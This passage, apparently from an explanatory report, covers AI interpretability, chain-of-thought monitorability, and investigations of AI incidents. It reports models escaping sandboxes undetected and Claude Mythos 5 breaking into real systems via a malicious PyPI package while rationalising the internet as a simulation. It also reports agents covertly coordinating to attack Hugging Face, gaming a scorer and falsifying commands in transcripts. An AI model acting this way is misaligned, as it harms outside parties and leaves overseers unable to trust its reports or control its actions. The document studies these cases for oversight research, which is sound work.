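| Memory of stored activations that persists between conversations | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

If a model the size of Gemma 3 1B took 1,000 latent steps instead of writing 1,000 tokens, the bound on its depth would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. Scaling up ordinary transformers raises the bound far less. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight model with written reasoning exceeds 17,000 by their count, and that depth has grown slowly in recent years.

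Not every recurrent design is deep. Mamba normally carries a hidden state from each token to the next, but an equivalent calculation can combine the tokens in parallel, just as 1,000 numbers can be summed in ten rounds by adding pairs in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore rate Mamba's depth as only moderately higher than a transformer's. A looped transformer, which repeats its layers k times before producing each token, has k times the depth of the same transformer without looping.

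A model's depth limits how much computation it can hide between tokens, but only tests of the finished model can show how much of that capacity it has learned to use. Researchers have trained models to do in one forward pass what they previously did in several written steps, which removes those steps from view without changing the depth.

### What makes a step readable

All these figures depend on which values someone counts as interpretable. If the tokens didn't count, the depth of an ordinary transformer would grow with every token it wrote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to decide which values count, though they give no formal definition.

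One way to test whether a step of written reasoning is readable is to see whether people can answer questions about the computation by looking only at that step. Researchers set up cases in which they know the truth, then ask a monitor, for example, whether they altered the prompt or which method the model used to solve a problem. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the step is unreadable, because the step may lack the information. To avoid this problem, researchers use a harder version of the test. They choose tasks that the model can solve only with written reasoning, then search for prompts that let it solve them without a monitor noticing. Models have struggled to do this.

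The other test is to ask what training pushed the step to be. If a model learned to write by imitating people or pleasing human readers, its text should use words as people do. Rewards for correct answers add a different pressure, which is to make the text useful to the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think that imitation still dominates in current reasoning models, but that much more training on results could change this. Ordinary activations fail this test because nothing in training makes them resemble language.

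Where the history is unclear, researchers can paraphrase the model's text. If the model reasons equally well from the reworded version, it was probably using the text's meaning rather than a code in the choice of words. Rewording can also disturb a model for trivial reasons, so researchers first train it briefly on the kind of text they will test. A model that secretly used "good" to mean "bad" could still pass this check, although Sheffield and colleagues think a model would be unlikely to develop a complete code of this kind by chance.

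Both approaches concern what a step contains, not how the model got from one step to the next. Some models write by diffusion, drafting a whole passage and revising it repeatedly. If one draft contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader can see that the answer changed but not why. Written reasoning often explains why, because it imitates people explaining themselves.

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that a developer could apply before training a model. They count a step as a readable bottleneck if it is "natural-language-rooted". To qualify, the model must first have learned to produce material that people understand, which can include code and images. At that step, it must output only tokens whose meaning comes from this early training, apart from a few special markers. Nobody may have altered the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data. It follows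 that training must not adjust the tokens as if they were activations, by passing small corrections back through them from later steps.

A step still qualifies if the model is later trained with rewards, however strong that training is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat readability as something that can decline during training and that researchers should keep testing, whereas Sheffield and colleagues treat it as a fact about how developers built the model and leave any decline to be detected by other measurements.

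### Text as storage, mixed words and broken English

Sheffield and colleagues imagine using a natural language autoencoder, the verbalizer and reconstructor pair from the previous section, as part of a model's reasoning. At each step, the system converts its final activations into a long passage of English, converts the passage back into activations and continues from them. Developers then train the whole system to get correct answers.

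Every intermediate state would look like English, so a rule that counts all text as readable would assign this system a low depth. But if converting activations to text loses almost nothing, the passages are only a way of storing activations, and the system is doing latent reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues reject this design because training directly rewards the text for encoding activations, so its words may stop meaning what they seem to mean. An auditor could still use an autoencoder to study a model, since their objection applies to using the text as a channel for reasoning.

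The two groups disagree about whether mixtures of words are interpretable. In soft thinking, the software feeds a weighted average of token embeddings back into the model instead of drawing one token. If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4, the next input is 0.6 times the embedding of "left" plus 0.4 times that of "right". Brown-Cohen and colleagues count this as interpretable because a person can read the list of probabilities and the model's training is unchanged. They accept that a series of these mixtures could represent a vast number of possible texts, but cite a study in which only a few of them mattered in practice.

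Sheffield and colleagues count the sum as opaque because such sums did not appear in the model's early training and no phrase in ordinary language works like one. Over 1,000 steps of reasoning, counting it as opaque makes the depth 1,000 times greater.

Which verdict is right probably depends on whether the developer goes on to train the model with mixtures. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' reason holds for a model that learned from ordinary text and meets mixtures only in use. Once a developer rewards the model for answers it reached through mixtures, training can give the exact proportions a meaning of their own, and a reader who sees 0.6 and 0.4 in a list could no longer tell what the model took from the mixture. Sheffield and colleagues' rule is safer for an overseer who can't check how a model was trained.

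Their rule is much more lenient about reasoning that training has made illegible. Suppose a model's reasoning starts as clear English and, after long training on results, turns into fragments that nobody can follow. Under their rule, this reasoning still counts as natural-language-rooted and the depth stays low, but the reasoning would fail Brown-Cohen and colleagues' question test.

Sheffield and colleagues deliberately did not require the text to be clear. Such a rule would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look like clean English, which could make it less faithful while seeming to improve it. They also think illegible text will be easier to fix if the model still depends on it. This is a reasonable choice for a measure of architecture, but it means that a low figure shows only that long reasoning has to pass through the text, so someone still has to check that the text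 can be read.

### A readable text, a faithful text and a successful monitor

A model's written reasoning may be clear without describing how the model reached its answer, and an accurate description may not help a monitor that can't judge it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four properties that people often confuse.

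| Property | Question | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can the observer see the reasoning? | Access to the text |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the text reflect the computation behind the answer? | Probes and interventions on activations |
| Mechanistic localizability | Does a compact part of the network control the behaviour? | Interventions on particular parts |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a given monitor detect the behaviour? | Accuracy on new cases, compared with a baseline |

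Some companies release only a summary of a model's written reasoning, which may leave out hesitation and corrections that a monitor would need. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, so a result for one monitor may not hold for another. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses "monitorability" more broadly, to mean how well anyone can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence.

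Li and colleagues ran two studies to test how these properties can occur separately. In one, the open-weight model DeepSeek-14B looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. The researchers fed its reasoning back into it and trained probes to detect whether the text contained particular steps, such as identifying a flaw. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98, but classifiers that read only the text did about as well. Compared with those classifiers, the probes also did no better on the model's own reasoning than on a different model's analysis. They may therefore have detected what the model was reading rather than how it had reached its conclusion.

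An intervention gave slightly better evidence. The researchers held the activations constant along the probe's direction for identifying a flaw, then let the model answer again. Its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for five random directions. The step identifying the flaw disappeared from 13 of the 27 texts that had contained it. These effects are of borderline statistical significance (p-values of 0.051 and 0.034). They suggest that the direction affects the model's output, but they don't show that the text is a faithful account of the computation.

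The monitor, a jury of three OpenAI models, had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the correct answer, and had to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 new cases its accuracy was 0.42, whereas labelling every analysis correct would have scored 0.53. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury labelled only four of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

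In one of these, the model claimed that a program reserved too little memory for two copies of a text because a null character in the middle would make the program underestimate the text's length. The jury accepted this claim, but it was wrong. In the programming language C, a null character marks the end of a text, and the functions that measure and copy the text both stop there. The program had reserved 2n + 1 places, exactly enough for two copies of n characters and one end marker.

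The jury had all the evidence, so a lack of information cannot explain its errors. Two people who labelled the same analyses agreed moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's kappa with each of them was about 0.15. The study is good evidence that a monitor can fail through its own limits. It is weaker evidence that the jury failed on faithful reasoning, because the reasoning may not have been faithful. Judging whether technical work is correct may also be harder than noticing a plan to cheat.

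The other study used 398 factual and scientific multiple-choice questions, each asked with and without a line stating that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B chose the endorsed answer in 112 cases. In 48 of these, it had answered correctly without the line, so the line probably caused the error. One question asked what a passage about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem referred to. The model correctly chose pilgrimages, but switched to the reconstruction of trade routes when told that a Stanford professor endorsed that answer. It didn't switch when the user suggested the same answer.

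A monitor with access to the reasoning and the correct answer classified all 22 test cases correctly. A rule based only on the final answer would have scored just as well, because the final answer was the endorsed one in every changed case and the correct one in every control. The perfect score therefore doesn't show whether the written reasoning helped.

Li and colleagues then tried to find where in the network the expert's supposed opinion took effect. They patched activations from a run without the line into a run with it and measured the share of the original preference that returned:

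R = (m_patched − m_hinted) / (m_clean − m_hinted)

Here m is how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the endorsed one. If m is 4 without the line, −2 with it and 1 after the swap, then R is 3/6, or 0.5. In seven tests of this kind, no part of the network reliably restored more in the changed cases than in the controls. An initial scan seemed promising, but its result did not replicate on new cases. The mechanism may be spread through the network, or the methods may have failed to detect it.

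The reasoning mentioned the expert in 73 per cent of the selected cases, so the influence is often visible. But a mention doesn't show that the model used the endorsement in the way the text describes.

Li and colleagues want researchers to report which links in this chain they tested and which they assumed. In their example, a university wants to audit a tutoring assistant for deference to supposed experts. The second study would justify using the monitor to flag changed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the reasoning as an account of how the assistant reached its answer. The university would need another test, such as editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, before treating the answer as based on the reasoning.

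### How monitorable the newest models are

Earlier results were encouraging. OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly monitorable, and that longer reasoning made them easier to monitor. In a separate study, it found that models struggled to control their reasoning even when told someone was monitoring it. Larger models had more control, though, which suggested the limitation might not last.

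OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Sheffield and colleagues, its system card describes the model's written reasoning as substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) also describes Astra as more capable and better at avoiding monitoring. The cause is unclear, though some press reports suggested a looped design. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's (2023). Sheffield and colleagues note that OpenAI's more recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times deeper than its immediate predecessors.

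In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published the results of AISI's pre-release model tests in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). They conclude that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, gives the main figures.

One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing any working. Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. These figures don't measure how deep Astra is, because a student's minutes don't correspond to steps of computation. But they show that a task must now be much harder before it forces a model to write, so an overseer who relied on last year's threshold would overestimate how much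 reasoning has to appear in the text.

In another test, models were told to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing it consistently over tens of thousands of words. This bears on the argument's weakest premise, because a model that can omit a chosen topic while still reasoning in text could omit the incriminating part. However, AISI has no figures for how often models omit content without being told to.

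AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access only to their actions. In the least protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. An unidentified newer model, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32 per cent. AISI excluded the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off.

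The sandbox figures show how an overseer might fare if monitoring had to rely on actions alone. They don't show that written reasoning has become less informative, because the monitor never read it. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

Developers may be able to counter it through training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a training objective improved monitoring in several settings, including for models whose reasoning had already become less informative. It distinguishes three reasons why monitoring fails: the text lacks the information, nobody can understand the text, or the monitor misjudges clear evidence, as Li and colleagues' jury did. The first is the most serious because even a better monitor can't recover information missing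 from the text.

Training for monitorability could teach a model to write reasoning that scores well without revealing any more. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning for legibility and coverage (whether it includes the steps a person would need to follow it), and advises developers not to train on those scores. It is better to reward a model for reasoning that helps a monitor predict its behaviour than for clear prose, since polished but empty text wouldn't help the monitor. No one has yet shown that the gains from this approach last through further training or hold up against a model that is trying to evade the monitor.

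## What internal inspection has caught, and what a clean result can rule out

As models' written reasoning becomes less informative, overseers have more reason to examine activations. They may want to flag a known kind of misbehaviour, explain an incident, or certify that nothing is seriously wrong with a model.

Flagging is the easiest to justify. A monitor for reward hacking, such as the probes in an earlier section, needs a known detection rate and false-positive rate on runs like those it will watch, and a false alarm does little harm if somebody then reads the transcript. An explanation concerns a single episode, so average rates are not enough. Investigators have to rule out other accounts of that episode, preferably by changing the supposed cause and running the model again. A certificate covers problems nobody has described, on inputs nobody has tried, so issuing one requires a reason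 to think the inspection would have found such a problem if there had been one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) attempts a certificate of this kind. It argues that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. A model is misaligned when its aims or behaviour depart from what its developers intend. The argument rests on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment assessment of them. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

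### A flaw that researchers planted

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a game in which one team put a flaw into a model and four others tried to identify it. The model had a hidden aim of exploiting biases in reward models, as did the misaligned Haiku 3.5 in an earlier section. Three of the four teams found the aim, some with the help of sparse autoencoders. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, whereas the fourth could only send the model prompts.

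The comparison doesn't show how much having the weights helped, because every team with the weights could also search the training text, which contained documents about the biases. The later audit of Haiku 3.5 is better evidence on this point, since AI agents with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could succeed without the training data.

The game also doesn't measure a false-alarm rate. All the teams examined the same model and knew that something was wrong with it. An auditor of a new model doesn't know whether anything is wrong, and a team that expects to find a hidden aim may build a case for one in a model that has none.

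### Suppressing a model's recognition of a test

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025, the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on noticing this. Researchers identified directions in the model's activations that represented being tested, suppressed them during the evaluations, and found that the model misbehaved more in some evaluations.

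Such a result needs the same random-direction control as the erasure tests for probes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 ordinary runs, in 10 of 100 when researchers suppress the direction that represents recognition of a test, and in 3 of 100 when they suppress a random direction equally strongly. Then about 7 of the 8 extra cases come from suppressing that recognition.

Even then, the direction may represent something besides being tested. If it also carries a general wariness of suspicious requests, removing it would make the model behave worse in real use too. The experiment is therefore a good reason to distrust the original test score, but the higher figure isn't an estimate of how often users will see the behaviour. Anthropic has since repeated this kind of experiment on Claude Mythos Preview, and the model's system card also covers test awareness that the model didn't put into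 words.

### A model that called the internet a simulation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the fullest account of internal inspection tools applied to a real incident. In four sets of exercises, Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

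In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a piece of data from a fictional company's network. Over about 1,880 actions, it searched for email services and phone numbers, opened an account on PyPI (the public repository that supplies most Python software), and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the live database of the company that owned the machine.

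The model's written reasoning called the internet a simulation throughout. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

Most of the evidence for the change came from text. The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79 per cent of these results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly labelled about 1 per cent as real, treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system, but interpreted them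 differently during the task.

The researchers also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When they added stronger signs that the system was real, at the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. One line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, although in 22 per cent of continuations the model then looked for a simulated way to do it.

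A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it came last in the text, but only 40 per cent when three of the model's own turns followed it. The model seems to have been continuing what it was already doing, more than acting on a settled belief about where it was.

The model's answers were unstable under questioning. Its replies mentioned possible real harm 13 per cent of the time ordinarily and 27 per cent of the time when the question promised that operators wouldn't read the reply. When a reply allowed some chance of harm and the researchers asked why the model was continuing, 56 per cent of the time it switched to stating with certainty that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back only 7 per cent of the time.

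### What the activations added

Anthropic then compared the model's statements with its activations, using NLAs and a simpler tool called the template lens. The lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in ordinary text. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, activations resembled those before words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched sentences.

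Of 234 actions where the reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated, 44 had an NLA description indicating that it was real. The researchers excluded cases where the nearby text contained doubts about the environment being simulated, since the description could have come from that text.

These 44 cases are still hard to interpret. In one, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page, while the NLA described a real Stripe payment page that had loaded. The page was real, so the activation may have recorded what kind of page it was without the model doubting its own account. Earlier tests also showed that NLAs invent details. The count would be easier to interpret alongside how often the same NLA describes things as real when a model is working in an actual simulation.

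In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the model was rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that there could be an innocent explanation, because the model may have been writing an argument that it was in a simulation and the NLA may have been describing that text.

In 225 of 300 answers, a second, unreleased model of similar ability said it would not go on if it knew the target was real, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway. Ten of the 210 showed a stable sign of rationalising, and the researchers found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. If they compared the 210 with only the 15 remaining answers, this is weak evidence of a difference, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a sample of 15 would contain no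 such sign nearly half the time.

Anthropic calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state. Its researchers trusted the written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because they have more experience interpreting them. The finding that Mythos 5 reasoned in a biased way would stand without the activations, but neither the text nor the activations settle whether the model was also being dishonest.

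Inspecting activations did not uncover the incidents either. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and the fourth incident was discovered when Anthropic assembled material for METR. A later scan of 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which Claude reviewed more closely, found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also ran its newer safeguards on the old transcripts. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. New monitors that review written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to classify the actions as having no real consequences. Audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

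### Investigations that worked from text

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) incident described in the opening section also involved Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) considers the attempt to plant malicious code the most severe case. The first sign of the incident came when AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes.

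Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the causes of Mythos 5's behaviour for AISI by rebuilding the situation as a simulation and questioning the model (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The team found similar results in other companies' models. Evaluators can therefore detect a mismatch between what a model says and what it does without access to its activations. The team warns that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder, and advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

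One disagreement from this case does call for internal evidence. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they had noticed the test. Transcripts can't settle this, because a model can notice a test without writing that it has. Researchers could investigate by suppressing the newer models' internal representation of being tested, as with Sonnet 4.5. If those models then became as aggressive as Mythos 5, recognition of the test would be the better explanation.

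The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident left far more text. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. While taking a hacking test that accidentally included some impossible tasks, the agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

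Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. Their two main sources were a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited written reasoning. Neither source contained activations, but the investigators could explain much of the agents' behavior from the text. Agents with impossible tasks sought a general way to fool the automatic scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

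The text record was useful partly because the agents had to coordinate through it. A plan involving hundreds of separate agents has to appear in their messages, whereas one agent can keep a decision within a single forward pass. But the investigators could not understand parts of the reasoning, and there was so much of it that they had to leave most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

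The agents had also learned to tamper with the record. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the text in some places showed a different command from the one that had run. Activations might reveal that an agent intended this, but a separate log of the computer's activity is better evidence of which command ran.

An investigation may also ask where a tendency came from. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. A more thorough investigation would retrain models without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour changes. Activations from one run can suggest where to look, as in the Opus 4.6 audit, which led researchers to badly translated training examples. Anthropic searched the training data for the source of Mythos 5's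 biased reasoning and found no single cause.

### How much a clean result should reassure

When an inspection finds nothing, how much safer the model looks depends on how likely the inspection was to find a problem. Let p be the chance of a serious problem before the inspection, d the chance that the inspection gives a warning if there is one, and f the chance of a false alarm if there isn't. Bayes' rule gives

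chance of a problem after no warning = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

For simplicity, suppose the inspection never raises a false alarm (f = 0) and detects three quarters of serious problems. If 100 of 1,000 models have a serious problem, the inspection misses 25 of them and passes all 900 sound models. Of the 925 models with a clean result, 25 therefore have a serious problem, or 2.7 per cent. The table gives this percentage for other detection rates, and for a problem that was less likely before inspection.

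| Detection rate (d) | Chance after a clean result, if it was 10% before | Chance after a clean result, if it was 1% before |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.95% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 0.50% |
| 75% | 2.7% | 0.25% |
| 99% | 0.11% | 0.01% |

With a detection rate of 5 per cent, the overseer learns almost nothing from a clean result. A low figure in the right-hand column is due mostly to the starting estimate of 1 per cent, which has to come from somewhere other than the inspection.

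Repeating an inspection helps only if the second attempt can catch what the first one missed. If two independent inspections each detect 75 per cent of problems and both find nothing, the chance that a problem exists falls from 10 to 0.7 per cent. But if both miss the same quarter of problems, perhaps because they rely on the same dictionary of features, the chance falls only to 2.7 per cent, however often the overseer repeats them.

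The detection rate is also the hardest number to obtain. Researchers can estimate it by planting problems and counting how many an auditor finds, as in the auditing game. But even if the auditor finds all ten planted problems, the true rate could be as low as 74 per cent, since an auditor with that rate would find all ten about one time in twenty. The estimate also applies only to problems like the planted ones. A flaw that arises by accident during training may look quite different inside the model from one that researchers planted using documents about a fictional study.

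Detection depends on the test inputs as much as on the methods. Anthropic had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope, so auditors had almost no chance of detecting a problem that appears only in that situation, whatever tools they used. Tools can also fail on the right inputs, as the NLA did when it missed the model's openly stated suspicion in the blackmail evaluation.

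### What internal access can tell apart

A capable model could make the detection rate of a behavioural test zero by acting exactly as a harmless one would. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, turns this worry into a set of theorems. They start from which situations an observer can tell apart:

s ≡ s′ if P(s) = P(s′)

P(s) is what the observer perceives in situation s, and ≡ means that two situations look the same to that observer. The observer has to draw the same conclusions about both, since it perceives the same thing in each.

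A strong model that draws every distinction a weaker one does can give the weaker model's answer to every question, so an evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell which model gave them. Harder questions don't help, because the strong model can fail those too. But a model that can't distinguish two questions with different answers must get at least one wrong. Behavioural tests can therefore show that a model draws a distinction, but without the model's cooperation they can't show that it lacks one.

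Mahran's result is about what is possible in principle. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a strong model has to know how the weaker one would respond and be able to compute that response every time, and the theorem doesn't establish that any real model can. But a mistake in the imitation wouldn't expose the deception, because an honest model might differ from the weaker one in the same way.

Internal access can separate models that behave identically, as it did for the two exclusive-or networks. It has a similar one-sided limit. If a probe p gives different readings for two inputs, the activations φ must differ:

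if p(φ(s)) ≠ p(φ(s′)), then φ(s) ≠ φ(s′)

If a probe reads only part of a hidden layer and finds no difference between two inputs, the layer may still distinguish them. In the counting network with the extra neuron h3, a probe that reads only h1 and h2 gets 1 and 0 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0). It misses h3, which is on only when the first input alone is on, and so is 0 for (0, 1) and 1 for (1, 0). In the original network, which has no h3, the same reading would prove that the hidden layer had lost the distinction, because h1 and h2 are the whole layer.

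An inspection can therefore show that something is absent only if it loses no information. A full trace meets that condition, but nobody can read it. The methods that produce readable output all lose some information. A probe keeps one number, a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activation with some error, and an NLA compresses the activation into a few short passages.

Mahran also shows when an additional source of evidence helps. Suppose a model controls one source, such as its written reasoning, and an evaluator checks that source against the others. The model can pass off situation s as s′ only if

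s ≡ s′ for all the other sources together, and s ≢ s′ for the source it controls

If an agent sends stolen data through Tor but writes that it is installing a package, the network log shows that the claim is false. This is roughly how AISI caught its incident. But the log is the same whether an agent uploads malicious code because it thinks the internet is a simulation or because it doesn't care. Among the usual sources, only the written reasoning distinguishes these cases, and the agent controls what it writes. Activations are the most plausible additional source of evidence about belief and motive, which is why even weak readings were worth having for Mythos 5.

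The theorem assumes that the model can't influence the other sources, but activations are part of the model. Training a model against an internal monitor can weaken the monitor's signal, because it rewards internal states that the monitor scores as harmless.

### The dispute over reliability

Amodei wants interpretability to work like a brain scan for models, with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Anthropic's stated goal in 2025 was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei's main reason is that a deceptive model would try to behave well, so its behaviour, including its answers to questions, is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive.

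Amodei was also encouraged that researchers had gone from finding a few readable neurons to finding millions of features, and then circuits that link features into steps. If that progress continued, Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Even if features are the right things to list, that list would be about 3 per cent complete at best.

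Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Current methods make errors and leave part of the computation unexplained, and researchers cannot tell when a search is complete, so they cannot confidently conclude that deception is absent. Nanda does not think black-box methods can offer high reliability either, and recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

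Amodei and Nanda agree that looking inside a network can reveal problems that other methods miss. They disagree about whether inspection can become reliable enough for a clean result to rule problems out. Nanda has the stronger case so far, because a method that detects "most" problems may still be far too unreliable to certify that a model has none. If a method detects 75 per cent of serious problems, a clean result lowers a 10 per cent chance of one only to 2.7 per cent. Amodei's argument about deception is still a good reason to look inside, because behavioural tests are weakest there, but the need for a reliable scan is not evidence that one is achievable.

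In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accordingly announced that Nanda's team would move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that stand in the way of advanced AI going well. The team would choose problems where its skills gave it an advantage, and judge progress by empirical results. Its disappointing trials of sparse autoencoders illustrate the benefit of this approach. Researchers can test whether a method detects harmful prompts better than a simpler one, but they have no obvious way to score a partial description of a model.

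Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety now or within 6 to 18 months, particularly monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Models have begun to cause real incidents, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Models' written reasoning is also becoming harder to monitor, which makes white-box monitoring more urgent.

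These reasons are about timing, and Lindsey doesn't claim that full understanding is impossible. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but its new priorities are mostly flagging and explaining, the two purposes that partial tools can serve. Certification still depends on covering problems that nobody has thought of. More accurate monitors for known problems help with that only if unknown problems leave similar traces.
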